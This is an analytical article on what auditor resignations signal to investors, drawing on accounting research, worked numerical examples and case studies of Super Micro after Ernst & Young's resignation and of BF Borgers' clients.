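A company's shares could fall after its auditor resigns even if nobody doubted its accounts, because the company has to find another auditor and may miss filing deadlines in the meantime. Blouin and colleagues cite a GAO estimate that mandatory changes of auditor would add at least 17 percent to first-year audit costs. For a company with a $1 million audit bill and a market value of $200 million, that is $170,000, or less than 0.1 percent of its value, whereas a 2.75 percent fall in its share price would reduce its value by $5.5 million.

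A lasting increase in fees could matter much more. If the new auditor charged this company an extra $500,000 every year, the cost in today's money would be about $5 million at a 10 percent discount rate, close to the whole fall. Griffin and Lont (2011), in *Audit fees around dismissals and resignations*, found that both the outgoing and incoming auditors charged unusually high fees around resignations, while fees around dismissals were lower than normal. But a high fee can also reflect doubts about the accounts, since an auditor that expects trouble usually does more work.

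It can also be difficult to replace the auditor with an equally reputable firm. *Auditor resignations and the market for audit services* (1999) compared 156 resignations with 375 dismissals and found that the six largest audit firms of the time were less likely to take over after a resignation than after a dismissal. Investors might mark down the shares because they expect a weaker auditor, even if they don't particularly suspect last year's figures.

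Arthur Andersen's collapse shows that investors can react to the loss of an auditor even when the auditor has made no judgment about the client. Shares in Andersen's clients fell as the firm collapsed, and Blouin and colleagues attribute this to a sudden drop in the perceived quality of its audits. Investors' concern was partly about the accounts, but it came from doubts about Andersen's work rather than from anything Andersen had discovered at a particular client.

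Comparisons among companies that all lost an auditor provide the best evidence that investors worry about specific accounts. Beneish and colleagues found that share prices fell at companies that disclosed a problem, but found no detectable fall at the others. Whisenant and colleagues found that investors reacted more strongly to doubts about reliability than to weak controls. The cost of finding a new auditor can't easily explain these differences unless it is much higher for companies with more serious problems. It may well be somewhat higher, because the new auditor can read the same warnings.

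Differences between companies are harder to interpret. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reports that Griffin and Lont (2010) found especially large falls at companies with previous securities lawsuits and a higher risk of bankruptcy. This fits the link to litigation risk in Shu's results. Shares in a company near bankruptcy could fall sharply because the company has a motive to misstate its accounts, or because it may need audited figures within weeks to keep its loans.

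If investors were mainly worried about the vacancy, the share price should recover most of its earlier fall when the company names a new auditor. Lynch (2008) studied companies that reported the departure before they had a successor, and found only a slight recovery when they named one. This suggests that investors were worried about the company itself, though a disappointing choice of successor could also have held the price down.

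## Do resignations predict restatements, lawsuits and business failure?

Companies have more problems in the years after their auditor resigns, including shareholder lawsuits and removal from a stock exchange. But investors could often see signs of trouble before the auditor left, and a resignation can cause some of the damage that follows it. There is much less evidence that resignations reveal problems outsiders could not have found in the published accounts.

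### What a resignation would have to predict

Suppose Harrow Valve goes bankrupt a year after its auditor, Pell, resigns. Pell may have left because of trouble that was already public, such as the loss of Harrow's largest customer, or because of trouble that outsiders didn't know about, such as forged contracts. The resignation was an early warning only in the second case.

A resignation can also come before any bad news and be useless to a careful investor. Harrow might have announced no problems even though its latest accounts showed that its debts had doubled and its cash was running out. Anyone who read those accounts could have predicted the bankruptcy just as well without hearing about Pell's resignation.

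A researcher can use logistic regression to compare companies whose accounts look equally bad:

log odds of failure = a + b × public risk score + c × resignation

The risk score comes from the published accounts, and "resignation" is 1 if the auditor resigned and 0 otherwise. The researcher estimates a, b and c from past cases. If c is zero, the resignation adds nothing to what the score predicts. If c is 0.7, the odds of failure are about twice as high at a company whose auditor resigned as at one with the same score whose auditor stayed, because e^0.7 is about 2. Resignations are rare, so this odds ratio is nearly the same as the likelihood ratio among companies that look alike from outside. The researcher should then test the equation on companies from later years, since an equation can fit old cases well and still predict badly.

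Resignations are too rare to warn of most trouble. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* counted 724 resignations in 81,691 company-years (one company in one year) from 2000 to 2016, or slightly under 1 percent. PCAOB staff put the rate of the most serious restatements at around 3 percent a year, which would mean about 2,450 of them in a sample this size. Even if every resignation had come before a different restatement, about 70 percent of the restatements would have had no resignation before them.

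### Lawsuits

*Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations* (Krishnan and Krishnan, 1997) compared companies whose auditors had resigned with two groups of companies that had dismissed theirs, one matched on industry and year and the other on year alone. Shareholders sue companies in some industries more than in others. If auditors leave software companies because software companies attract lawsuits, only the comparison across industries will show it, since the other compares software companies with each other.

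Companies whose auditors resigned differed from companies that dismissed their auditors in several traits related to the risk of a lawsuit. These included financial distress, the variability of the company's abnormal stock returns, the auditor's tenure and whether the auditor had modified its opinion, particularly by adding a going-concern paragraph. Krishnan and Krishnan also scored each company with an existing model for predicting lawsuits. The higher a company's score, the more likely it was that its auditor had resigned rather than been dismissed.

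This is good evidence that auditors leave visibly risky clients. But the score only estimates the chance of a lawsuit, so it doesn't show that lawsuits followed, and an investor could have calculated much the same score before the auditor left. The comparison groups had also just changed auditors, so the study doesn't show how much riskier these clients were than the large majority of companies, which kept their auditors.

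*Auditor resignation and risk factors* looked at what happened to clients after their auditors resigned, because data from before a resignation probably miss what the auditor privately knows, and that knowledge is likely to become public in time. Within three years of a resignation, the clients were more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, have problems with their internal controls and lose their listing on a national stock exchange.

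We would expect this if the auditors had known about hidden trouble. But a resignation can also cause a lawsuit. Shareholders who sue over false accounts usually have to show that they lost money when the truth came out. If Harrow's shares drop 30 percent on the day it reports Pell's departure, the shareholders' lawyers can point to a loss on a specific date and quote the auditor's letter. Some of the extra lawsuits might not have happened if the auditors had left quietly.

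Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only suits that survive the company's first motion to dismiss, because a judge has then accepted that the complaint, if true, describes a violation of the law. This would exclude most of the weak suits that lawyers filed because the price fell.

### Financial distress and delisting

Several early studies linked resignations to the risk of bankruptcy, including those by Krishnan and Krishnan and by DeFond, Ettredge and Smith, both from 1997. Researchers often measure this risk with the Z-score, a formula that the finance scholar Edward Altman built from figures anyone can look up:

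Z = 1.2A + 1.4B + 3.3C + 0.6D + 1.0E

A is working capital, B is retained earnings, C is profit before interest and tax, and E is sales, each divided by total assets. D is the market value of the company's shares divided by its liabilities. For example, a company might have $100 million of assets, $5 million of working capital, $10 million of retained earnings, $2 million of profit before interest and tax, and $90 million of sales. If its shares are worth $40 million and it owes $80 million, its Z-score is about 1.5.

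*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* treats any company with a score below 1.8 as at high risk of bankruptcy. About 20 percent of its company-years were in this group. Once the researchers controlled for other traits, a resignation alone had no clear link to a low score the year before. The link appeared only when the company had also reported the departure before it had a new auditor. So it isn't certain that resigning auditors are generally leaving companies in visible distress.

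What a resignation predicts may depend on when it happened. *Resignations by the big 4 and the market for audit services* (2006) found that the Big Four resigned from more clients in 2003 than in 2001, and that the clients they left in 2003 showed significantly less financial stress. It attributes this to auditors becoming much more conservative after Enron's collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A resignation in 2003 was therefore weaker evidence of financial distress than one in 2001, and studies of the 1990s may be a poor guide to resignations today.

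The resignations of 2003 were not necessarily less informative about hidden trouble. When an auditor leaves a client whose accounts look healthy, investors can't attribute the departure to distress they already knew about. The auditor has either become more cautious in general or seen something the accounts don't show.

Delistings are especially hard to interpret, because an auditor's departure can cause one. A company whose auditor quits halfway through the audit may miss the exchange's deadline for publishing audited accounts, and the exchange can then begin removing its shares from trading. Resignations would therefore probably lead to some extra delistings even if auditors chose which clients to leave at random. It would help to look separately at auditors that resigned just after finishing an audit, since their clients had most of a year to find a replacement.

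Outcomes after a resignation also differ with the size of the next auditor. In *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations*, Catanach and colleagues (2011) followed companies after a resignation and compared those that hired a large international firm with those that hired a smaller one. The companies that hired smaller firms had weaker long-term financial ratios, survived for less time and more often had bad outcomes. This shows that investors should pay attention to which auditor a company hires next, but not whether resignations predict failure, because every company in the comparison had lost its auditor to a resignation.

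*Auditor Resignations and the Importance of Monitoring Client Acceptance Risk* (Irving and Walker, 2012), a summary of the same research for practitioners, notes that the companies smaller firms took on were riskier on several measures, so the smaller firms may not have made anything worse. Before accepting a client whose auditor had resigned, large firms considered when the resignation happened and whether they themselves had the right expertise.

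For an investor, a company's choice of a small audit firm is a bad sign whether large firms avoid companies that are going to fail or small firms audit them badly. It is a weak sign, though, because a small company with a small budget would probably have hired a small firm anyway.

### Executives who leave

Menon and Williams (2008), in *Management turnover following auditor resignations*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs were more likely to leave companies whose auditor had resigned than companies of similar size in the same industry or companies that had chosen to change auditors. Turnover in both jobs was higher still where the company had disclosed reportable events connected with the resignation.

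An auditor's resignation is probably part of the reason managers are replaced afterwards. Menon and Williams argue that directors have good reason to replace managers after losing an auditor, both to improve the company's accounts and to restore trust in them. It would therefore be odd to say that the resignation successfully predicted the managers' departure.

Outsiders can still learn something from turnover, because directors can look at evidence that investors never see. If directors investigate and then remove the finance chief, they may have found that the auditor's concerns had merit. But a board under pressure may also remove a blameless finance chief to calm shareholders.

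### Restatements, and which came first

Later restatements are an imperfect test of whether a resignation was a warning, because restatements also make a later resignation much more likely, as *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* found. The increase seemed to come partly from restatements that companies announced in a press release. Companies with more severe restatements were also more likely to end up with a smaller auditor. The study's explanation is that auditors take a restatement as a sign that the client has become riskier.

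An invented example shows how this can mislead a researcher who ignores the order of events. Suppose 300 of 10,000 companies announce a restatement in June. Between January and May, auditors resign from 1 percent of the companies that will restate and 1 percent of those that won't. Between July and December, they resign from another 1 percent of the companies that did not restate, but from 6 percent of those that did.

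| | Restating companies (300) | Other companies (9,700) | Restating companies' share of resignations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignations, January to May | 3 | 97 | 3% |
| Resignations, July to December | 18 | 97 | 16% |
| Whole year | 21 | 194 | 10% |

An investor who heard in March that an auditor had resigned would have learned nothing about the chance of a restatement, because 3 percent of the companies that had lost an auditor by then went on to restate, the same share as among all companies. The full-year figures could easily mislead a researcher into concluding that a resignation triples the chance of a restatement, because restating companies account for 10 percent of resignations but only 3 percent of companies.

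The signal is also weak in real figures. Audit Analytics' *CFO and Auditor Departures Near Restatements* (2011) reported that about 24 percent of companies lose a finance chief or an auditor in a given year, compared with about 37 percent of companies that file a restatement. If 3 percent of companies restate, such a departure raises the chance of a restatement from 3 percent to only about 4.6 percent. The figures combine auditors with finance chiefs and resignations with dismissals. They also cover departures near a restatement, so the restatement may have caused some of them.

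A resignation can lead to a restatement even if the auditor that resigned knew of no mistake. The new firm goes through the books without having approved last year's figures, and it may find an old mistake that the previous firm missed. Dismissals also bring in a new firm, so researchers can check for this by comparing the two kinds of departure. If restatements follow both equally often, the new firm's review could explain all of them.

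Some researchers use the M-score instead of waiting for restatements. This formula, developed by Messod Beneish, is based on patterns common among companies that manipulate their accounts, such as unpaid customer bills growing faster than sales. In *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk*, more than half of all company-years had scores above the cutoff for likely manipulation. Far fewer companies ever restate, so most of these companies were probably doing nothing seriously wrong. As with bankruptcy risk, a resignation by itself was not significantly linked to a high score the year before.

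The same study did find that, among companies that changed auditors, resignations were more likely when the previous year's accounts contained large discretionary accruals that raised profit. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash, and discretionary accruals are those that a statistical model can't explain by the company's ordinary business. Resignations were also more likely at companies with "bloated" balance sheets, which can result from years of overstated profits.

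So auditors do seem to leave clients whose accounts look aggressive. But researchers judged aggressiveness from published accounts, as an investor could. The Swedish study of bankrupt small companies, which linked resignations to accounting fraud but not consistently to other frauds, is still better evidence that some auditors act on what only they know.

### Super Micro after Ernst & Young

Ernst & Young (EY) resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer in October 2024, long enough ago to compare the warning with what happened next. EY was working on its first audit of the company, for the year that ended in June 2024. In late July it told the audit committee that it had concerns about governance, transparency and internal controls, according to Super Micro's *Form 8-K* (2024) of December 2. The board set up a special committee to investigate these concerns. EY received the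 special committee's interim findings on October 2 and resigned on October 24. Super Micro reported the resignation on October 30, the last day the rules allowed.

The shares fell 33 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. Investors already had reasons to worry. Super Micro had paid a $17.5 million penalty in 2020 to settle SEC charges over its accounting. In August 2024 Hindenburg Research, a firm that bets on share prices falling, had accused it of manipulating its accounts. A month later The Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department was looking into the company.

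EY had raised its concerns about a month before Hindenburg published, so it can't simply have been reacting to the accusations. The shares lost a third of their value in a day, so investors must have thought they had learned something new from the resignation. Part of the fall, though, may have reflected a fear that the company would have no audited accounts and would lose its Nasdaq listing.

EY wrote that it was resigning as Super Micro's auditor because of "information that has recently come to our attention," according to RTTNews' *Super Micro Computer Stock Plunges After Resignation Of Ernst & Young*. It had lost confidence in both management and the audit committee, where an auditor would normally take its doubts about management.

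The former auditor's letter to the SEC seems to have added little. A trader posting anonymously on an investors' forum as Money Thrill paraphrased it, which is weak evidence of what it said. According to the paraphrase, EY agreed with the first eight paragraphs of the company's disclosure and had no basis to agree or disagree with the rest. EY would have been confirming the account of its own departure and declining to vouch for statements it couldn't check, which is milder than disputing them.

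### What the special committee found

The special committee had one member, Susie Giordano, a lawyer who had joined the board in August 2024 to lead the investigation. Her outside lawyers spent more than 9,000 hours on it over more than three months, and forensic accountants spent another 2,500. They interviewed 68 people and collected more than 9 million documents.

The committee examined 52 sales, including two that EY had picked out, and did not disagree with how the company had accounted for revenue in any quarter. It found no evidence of fraud or misconduct by managers or directors, and said the facts did not support EY's resignation or conclusions. Super Micro's shares rose more than 20 percent on the morning of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*.

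This was a substantial investigation, but the board that EY had criticized appointed the investigator. The findings are also less favorable to the company than the headline. The committee looked into nine people whom Super Micro had taken back after they resigned following a 2017 accounting investigation, and found that the company had sometimes failed to tell its audit committee or its auditor promptly about these arrangements. Super Micro did not tell EY before signing a consulting deal in June 2024 with its former finance chief, who had left after the 2017 investigation.

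EY raised its concerns with the audit committee the following month. The special committee blamed the lapses on the finance chief's handling of the process and found no bad faith. Still, an auditor that learns its client has quietly rehired the former finance chief can reasonably wonder what else it hasn't been told. EY could have been right not to rely on what it was told even if the accounts were entirely correct.

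### The accounts, the controls and the exports

Super Micro hired BDO as its new auditor on November 18, 2024. Gerut (2024), in *Super Micro just hired a new auditor*, thought this might save the company's Nasdaq listing. Super Micro said in December 2024 that it did not expect to restate any earlier accounts. A second investigation led by independent directors ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that the company's earlier financial statements were unreliable (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

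The business has also grown quickly. Super Micro (2026) reported unaudited sales of $39.1 billion for the year to June 2026, up from $22.0 billion the year before, and net income of $2.2 billion.

EY's worry about internal controls has held up much better. Super Micro reported that its controls were ineffective as of June 30, 2025, and its annual report repeated earlier disclosures of material weaknesses, according to Particle News' *Super Micro slides as 10-K reiterates material weaknesses in financial controls*. BDO could therefore have given these controls a clean opinion only by disagreeing with its own client. In 2026, federal prosecutors in New York sent the company a grand jury subpoena that covered its compliance program and internal controls.

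The special committee had also recommended hiring a more experienced finance chief, and the board agreed to begin looking at once. The replacement started in October 2026, almost two years later (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*).

In March 2026 prosecutors indicted three people connected with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. One was Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who was a senior vice president and a director. Prosecutors allege that the group set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive officials after the real ones had gone to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

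The indictment seems to support EY's concerns, though it may not prove that EY was right. EY had questioned 11 export transactions, and in 2024 the special committee found no evidence that anyone at the company was trying to evade export rules or knew that products might be diverted. Gerut points out that, according to the dates in Liaw's court records, the alleged smuggling was under way during that investigation. Liaw had also left the company during the earlier accounting investigation and returned in 2021. This matches the description of the nine people whose return the committee examined, although Super Micro did not name them.

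But the two export matters are different. National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026) notes that the 2024 review dealt largely with shipments that might have gone to Russia, while the indictment is about China. If the prosecutors prove their case, EY will have been right to be wary of the company, though nothing made public so far shows that it knew of the alleged scheme.

### Was the warning right?

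Whether EY's resignation was a good warning depends on what it was supposed to be a warning of.

| Outcome | Had it happened by October 2026? | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement of earlier accounts | No sign of one | The company's own directors led both investigations |
| Weak internal controls | Yes | EY had named this problem in July 2024 |
| Business failure | No | Demand for AI servers was booming |
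| New finance chief | Yes | EY's warning led to the investigation that recommended it |
| Crime by insiders | Alleged, not proved | Apparently not the shipments that EY had asked about |

A researcher who tested resignations against restatements would count this one as a false alarm, but a researcher who used control weaknesses or executive turnover, which are also standard measures, would count it as a correct warning.

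The more outcomes a researcher counts as trouble, the more often a resignation will seem to have predicted it. Suppose there are five kinds of trouble, each with an independent 10 percent chance of striking an ordinary company within three years. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent, so a resignation that carried no information would seem to have predicted trouble about two times in five. In practice, troubles tend to occur together, which lowers the figure, but a researcher should still choose the outcome before looking at what happened.

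EY wrote in its resignation letter that it could no longer rely on what managers and the audit committee told it. It did not predict a restatement, a bankruptcy or a crime, so the fairest test is whether managers and the committee were giving EY the information it needed. The company's own investigators found at least one important occasion when the company had not done so. They also concluded that this didn't justify the resignation, but outsiders can't properly judge that conclusion without knowing what EY learned that October.

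## How does the real reason for a departure get hidden?

Ernst & Young told Super Micro in writing that it no longer trusted the company's managers, and Super Micro reported that the firm had resigned. An auditor with the same doubts can leave without investors learning of those doubts. The company may dismiss the auditor first, or the two may arrange a quiet handover, without any false statement in the filing. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that are harder for a company to control, such as whether it has a new auditor ready.

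### A resignation reported as a dismissal

Suppose Pell, the invented auditor of Harrow Valve, calls the company on a Thursday to say that Pell's partners will vote on Monday on whether to resign. Harrow's audit committee dismisses Pell over the weekend. Harrow then reports a dismissal, which Pell can't dispute in its letter. Harrow must still disclose any disagreement or reportable event, but investors won't learn that Pell was considering resigning.

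In the earlier example of 10,000 companies, auditors resigned from 30 companies that were hiding a misstatement and 95 that were not. Suppose another 900 companies dismiss their auditors for ordinary reasons, and 5 percent of them are hiding a misstatement, the same share as in the whole market. Suppose also that half of the 30 that were hiding a misstatement instead dismiss their auditors just before the auditors can resign.

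| What the company reports | Hiding a misstatement | Sound accounts | Chance of a misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation, honest labels | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Dismissal, honest labels | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| Resignation, half relabelled | 15 | 95 | 14% |
| Dismissal, half relabelled | 60 | 855 | 7% |

The likelihood ratio of a stated resignation falls from 6 to 3. Investors can't recover the lost information from the dismissals, because the 15 resignations disguised as dismissals are mixed in with 900 ordinary dismissals.

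Relabelling resignations weakens the warning signal because troubled companies do it more often than sound ones. If half the sound companies did it too, there would be about 62 stated resignations, 15 of them from misstating companies, so the chance that a stated resignation came from a misstating company would still be 24 percent. Sound companies also dislike reporting a resignation, but a company with something to hide probably has more reason to avoid it.

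It's hard to know how often companies dismiss auditors who were about to resign, because the conversation before a dismissal leaves no public record. Scholz suggested in her 2003 study that some dismissals are implicit resignations. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* likewise proposes that some companies dismiss an auditor to head off a resignation, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

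The label can also mislead in the other direction, when a company reports a resignation that was the board's idea. According to ICAEW's *Shareholder involvement* (2005), a paper from the main professional body for accountants in England and Wales, a board that has quarreled with its auditor may ask it to resign in the hope that another auditor will be more sympathetic.

An auditor can also make its exit look orderly by giving the client time to prepare. If Pell hints in May that it may not continue, Harrow can find a successor over the summer and announce both changes together. If Pell said definitely that it was leaving, the four-day disclosure period would probably start, so a vague hint suits both sides better. Only the orderly departure would appear in the filings as a resignation, though it may well be a milder warning than a dismissal made to head off an angry resignation.

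### Filings that reveal very little

*Is there transparency in auditor change disclosures?* (Calderon, Ofobike and Cheh, 2007) examined the reasons companies gave for changing auditors in a small sample of 8-Ks. The companies used boilerplate and treated the Item 304 disclosure requirements as a checklist. Several of the changes came after going-concern doubts or serious control weaknesses, and many companies were not fully forthright about them. Calderon and colleagues concluded that neither auditors nor their clients seemed to take the disclosures seriously.

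Two filings reproduced in *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* use similar wording for an unexplained resignation and a replacement after competitive bidding. In June 2015 the audit firm Skoda Minotti resigned from Abakan. Abakan denied any disagreements or reportable events, mentioned that Skoda's reports had assumed the company would continue as a going concern, and gave no reason for the resignation. In July 2016 the utility American Electric Power replaced Deloitte with PricewaterhouseCoopers and made much the same denials, but it also explained that it had invited several firms, including Deloitte, to bid for the audit.

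A company with a harmless reason for an auditor's departure can volunteer it, and the former auditor can object if it's false. Silence should therefore be a slightly bad sign, but it can't be a very bad one because so many companies give no reason, including many that have nothing to hide and were advised by a lawyer to keep the filing short.

The best evidence on whether the disclosures help comes from Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens, who studied about 1,400 dismissals. Roddel (2021), in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, reports that companies that disclosed a disagreement or another concern of the auditor's were no more likely to restate their accounts later. The disclosures didn't help predict delistings either, according to the paper's abstract, which Marsh reproduces in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*.

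Burks attributes this to companies disclosing these concerns too rarely and inconsistently. If 100 companies dismiss their auditors after a dispute and only 10 admit it, the other 90 will be among the companies that deny having one. The disputes that companies disclose may also often be ones the auditor won, which would leave no error to correct.

This suggests that investors may have been overreacting when, as Whisenant and colleagues found, share prices fell after companies disclosed reportable events. But that study included resignations, which Burks and Stevens left out, and shareholders care about more than restatements. A warning that managers can't be trusted could reasonably lower a share price even if the accounts turn out to be correct.

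### Why auditors stay quiet

British auditors write their own statements when they leave, so they can't blame the company's drafting, but they have rarely used these statements to disclose concerns. ICAEW cites research by Moizer and Porter on 609 changes of auditor at listed British companies in the 1990s. Auditors made only seven statements describing circumstances that shareholders or creditors ought to know about.

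Most of the other 602 changes may have been routine, but ICAEW's working party said it couldn't assess how many had deserved a statement. Dunn and Stewart found a reason to doubt the many auditors who reported nothing. They inferred from incoming auditors' fees, and from how those auditors reported on the accounts, that the new firms had little confidence in their predecessors' assurances. This evidence is indirect, because a new auditor may also charge more while it learns the business.

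An auditor owes its client confidentiality, so it needs a legal reason to publish what it learned during the audit. The Companies Act 1985 gave British auditors one by making it a crime to withhold anything they believed shareholders should know. But the Act left that judgment to the auditor, so an auditor that wanted to avoid trouble could decide that shareholders didn't need to know about a problem.

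ICAEW's working party considered two other motives, reluctance to criticize a former client and fear of legal liability, but found it difficult to tell how much either mattered. The reluctance is partly commercial, because the executives who help choose auditors might hesitate to hire a firm that had publicly accused its last client. Investors would benefit from a warning, but they don't hire auditors and usually can't tell when a firm has kept quiet.

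Auditors' fear of being sued was partly mistaken. Because the law required the statement, an auditor had a defense against a defamation claim unless the company could show malice. To block publication, the company had to persuade a court that the auditor was using the statement to get "needless publicity for defamatory matter." In the leading case, the judge thought this would require proof of a motive close to dishonesty. But no official guidance explained this, and an auditor that wanted to be sure had to pay for legal advice.

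That case also shows how speaking up could hurt an auditor even when the law was on its side. In 2000 PricewaterhouseCoopers told Jarvis, a British listed company, that some of its policies on recognizing income called for extra audit work. Jarvis objected to the higher fee. PricewaterhouseCoopers resigned and sent a statement of the circumstances, which Jarvis was supposed to pass on to its shareholders and creditors. Jarvis asked a court to block the statement, and briefed the press while the case was pending and the auditor had to keep silent. It dropped the case just before trial. The court disapproved and made Jarvis pay the auditor's costs, but by then Jarvis had delayed the statement and told its own version first.

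The working party wanted to remove the auditor's discretion, so that shareholders of listed companies would always learn the circumstances. It accepted that many of the resulting statements would matter little, but preferred this to the American system, which it thought risked being "more managed," with the company and auditor agreeing on what the form would contain. Quantum Data Energy's complaint about Crowe suggests that making auditors give reasons doesn't solve the problem by itself.

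### Does the company have a new auditor ready?

A company that planned to change auditors will usually have a successor by the time it announces the departure. If it files one 8-K about the departure and another days or weeks later about the new auditor, the departure may have taken it by surprise. Investors can see this gap even if they don't trust the company's stated reason.

Lynch (2008) found that when a company's first filing reported only the auditor's departure, its shares had an average abnormal return of −2.28 percent that day. When one filing covered both the departure and the new auditor, there was no significant reaction. Among companies that filed twice, the average return was −2.86 percent for resignations, −2.04 percent for refusals to stand for re-election, and −1.06 percent for dismissals.

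So investors reacted even when the company said it had dismissed its auditor, as they would if they suspected that some of these dismissals were disguised resignations. If ordinary dismissals had no effect and disguised resignations had the same effect as stated ones, a fall of 1.06 percent would imply that about 37 percent of these dismissals were disguised. That estimate is probably too high, because a company that fires its auditor without a replacement may worry investors for other reasons, such as the risk of late accounts.

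Lynch's result is hard to reconcile with that of Beneish and colleagues, who found no price effect for resignations without a disclosed problem. Some of the resignations in Lynch's sample may have come with such a disclosure, which would make the average price fall larger. Some of the unexplained resignations that Beneish and colleagues studied may have been orderly, with a successor already in place. Neither possibility clearly accounts for the whole difference.

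*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* sorted 3,186 changes from 2000 to 2016 in the same way.

| Reported as | New auditor at once | Gap before new auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 1,962 | 500 |
| Resignation | 291 | 433 |

About 60 percent of the stated resignations left a gap between one auditor's departure and the next one's start, compared with 20 percent of the dismissals. The median gap was 14 days, and a quarter of the gaps lasted more than 43 days. The researchers inferred the number of filings from these dates, so a company whose auditor left on a Monday and whose new auditor started that Wednesday would have been counted as filing twice, even if it reported both events in one 8-K.

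The researchers then examined the 664 changes for which they had enough data, using the M-score for manipulation and the Z-score for bankruptcy risk to test whether the companies' accounts had looked suspicious in the year before the change. In their regressions, a resignation combined with a gap was associated with an extra 17 percentage points in the probability of a suspicious M-score and an extra 19 points in the probability of high bankruptcy risk. They concluded that the combination identifies the worst cases.

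The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The 17-point estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. Both figures also have to be added to separate estimates for a resignation alone and a gap alone, most of which are negative. In total, a company with both signs was about 14 points more likely to have a suspicious M-score than a company with neither, but only about 3 points more likely to be at high risk of bankruptcy. The researchers say an alternative analysis supported their results, but they don't publish its figures.

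A gap between an auditor's departure and the next appointment can also be innocent. A careful audit committee might take six weeks to compare bids, and Cooley notes that companies may report the departure and the appointment in one filing but don't have to. A company with something to hide can avoid a gap by persuading its auditor to delay a formal decision until the next firm is ready. The more investors treat gaps as a warning sign, the more reason companies have to do this.

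### Departures late in the year

Companies almost always sign up their auditor early in the fiscal year. A company that dismisses its auditor in November has usually changed its mind within months, and Burks thinks a developing dispute over the accounts is a leading possible reason. Roddel reports that dismissals in the second half of the year, or during the audit work after year-end, raised the chance of a later restatement by roughly 40 percent. Yet companies that dismissed their auditors late were no more likely to disclose a dispute than those that did so early.

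An increase of 40 percent is useful but modest. If 10 percent of companies would otherwise restate, it raises that to 14 percent, so an investor who treated every November dismissal as a sign of false accounts would usually be wrong.

The pattern is similar for companies that change auditors during the final stage of an audit. Kim and colleagues found that they were more likely to restate their accounts or receive a going-concern opinion in the first year with their new auditor. Yet the later a company changed auditors, the fewer adverse events it disclosed, which is the opposite of what Item 304 is meant to achieve.

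*Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* classed auditor departures as "abrupt" if they fell outside the period between the audit report and the shareholders' meeting. Companies with abrupt departures had worse operating performance and were more likely to have control weaknesses and to lose their stock exchange listing in the following year.

A late change could cause some of these problems, because the new auditor has little time to learn the business and the accounts may be late. According to Marsh, Burks and Stevens considered this and concluded that undisclosed conflicts with the outgoing auditor explained the timing pattern better. Their result also held after they accounted for the problems that companies disclosed in their filings.

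The dismissal may also follow trouble that investors already know about. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2013), in *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements*, found that companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors after severe restatements, mainly when the auditor was not one of the Big Four. A company that announces a large error in August and fires its auditor in October may be trying to improve its accounts. An investor should check whether the company has recently restated before reading anything into a late dismissal.

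### The clients of BF Borgers

In May 2024 the SEC barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its only audit partner from auditing companies that report to the agency. The SEC found that the firm had deliberately and systematically failed to follow auditing standards and had falsely claimed in its reports that it followed them (Hamilton, 2024, *SEC Nails BF Borgers and Ben Borgers*). Each client then had to report the loss of its auditor on an 8-K.

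BF Borgers could no longer appear before the SEC, so it couldn't provide a letter agreeing with its clients' disclosures (Debevoise, 2024). SEC staff guidance let those clients state that their old auditor was barred instead of filing a letter from it (SEC, 2024).

Many of BF Borgers' former clients probably had no successor waiting. An investor who looked only for sudden departures, missing letters and gaps between auditors would have seen warning signs at many companies at once, even though none of the departures happened because of something BF Borgers found in the companies' books.

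Suppose we add 100 such departures to the example with honest labels. The companies report all of them as resignations, and 5 of the 100 are hiding a misstatement. There would then be 225 resignations, 35 of them at misstating companies, and the chance of a misstatement after a resignation would fall from 24 percent to about 16 percent. An investor who recognizes the audit firm's name can set these cases aside, but a researcher working from a database has to know to exclude them, as Holowczak and colleagues did with the former clients of Arthur Andersen.

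Signals based on timing would fail differently, because some forced auditor changes would look planned. Many companies with a December year-end publish their audit report in March and hold their shareholders' meeting in May or June. A forced change in early May would often count as "planned" under the definition in *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk*.

The clients' accounts were still a cause for concern because nobody had audited them properly, and more than 5 percent may well have contained material errors. But investors should have based that concern on the SEC's findings about BF Borgers, which applied to all its clients, not on any particular client's 8-K.

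### Does opinion shopping work?

A company may also hide the reason for a change of auditor because it is opinion shopping, or looking for a firm that will accept accounting the old one rejected. Early studies found little sign that this succeeded. Companies that switched were no more likely than others to receive a clean opinion from the new auditor, according to a review of the research by DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*

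That comparison can miss successful shopping, because the companies that shop tend to deserve bad opinions. Suppose a company has an 80 percent chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 50 percent chance if it switches. Switching helps, even though the company will still receive a bad opinion half the time. Lennox (2000) estimated both chances for British companies and found that the difference between them helped explain which companies switched. Newton and colleagues (2016) used the same approach in the US and found signs that companies shopped for better opinions on their internal controls. The method's weakness is that nobody can observe the opinion a company would have received from the auditor it didn't choose.

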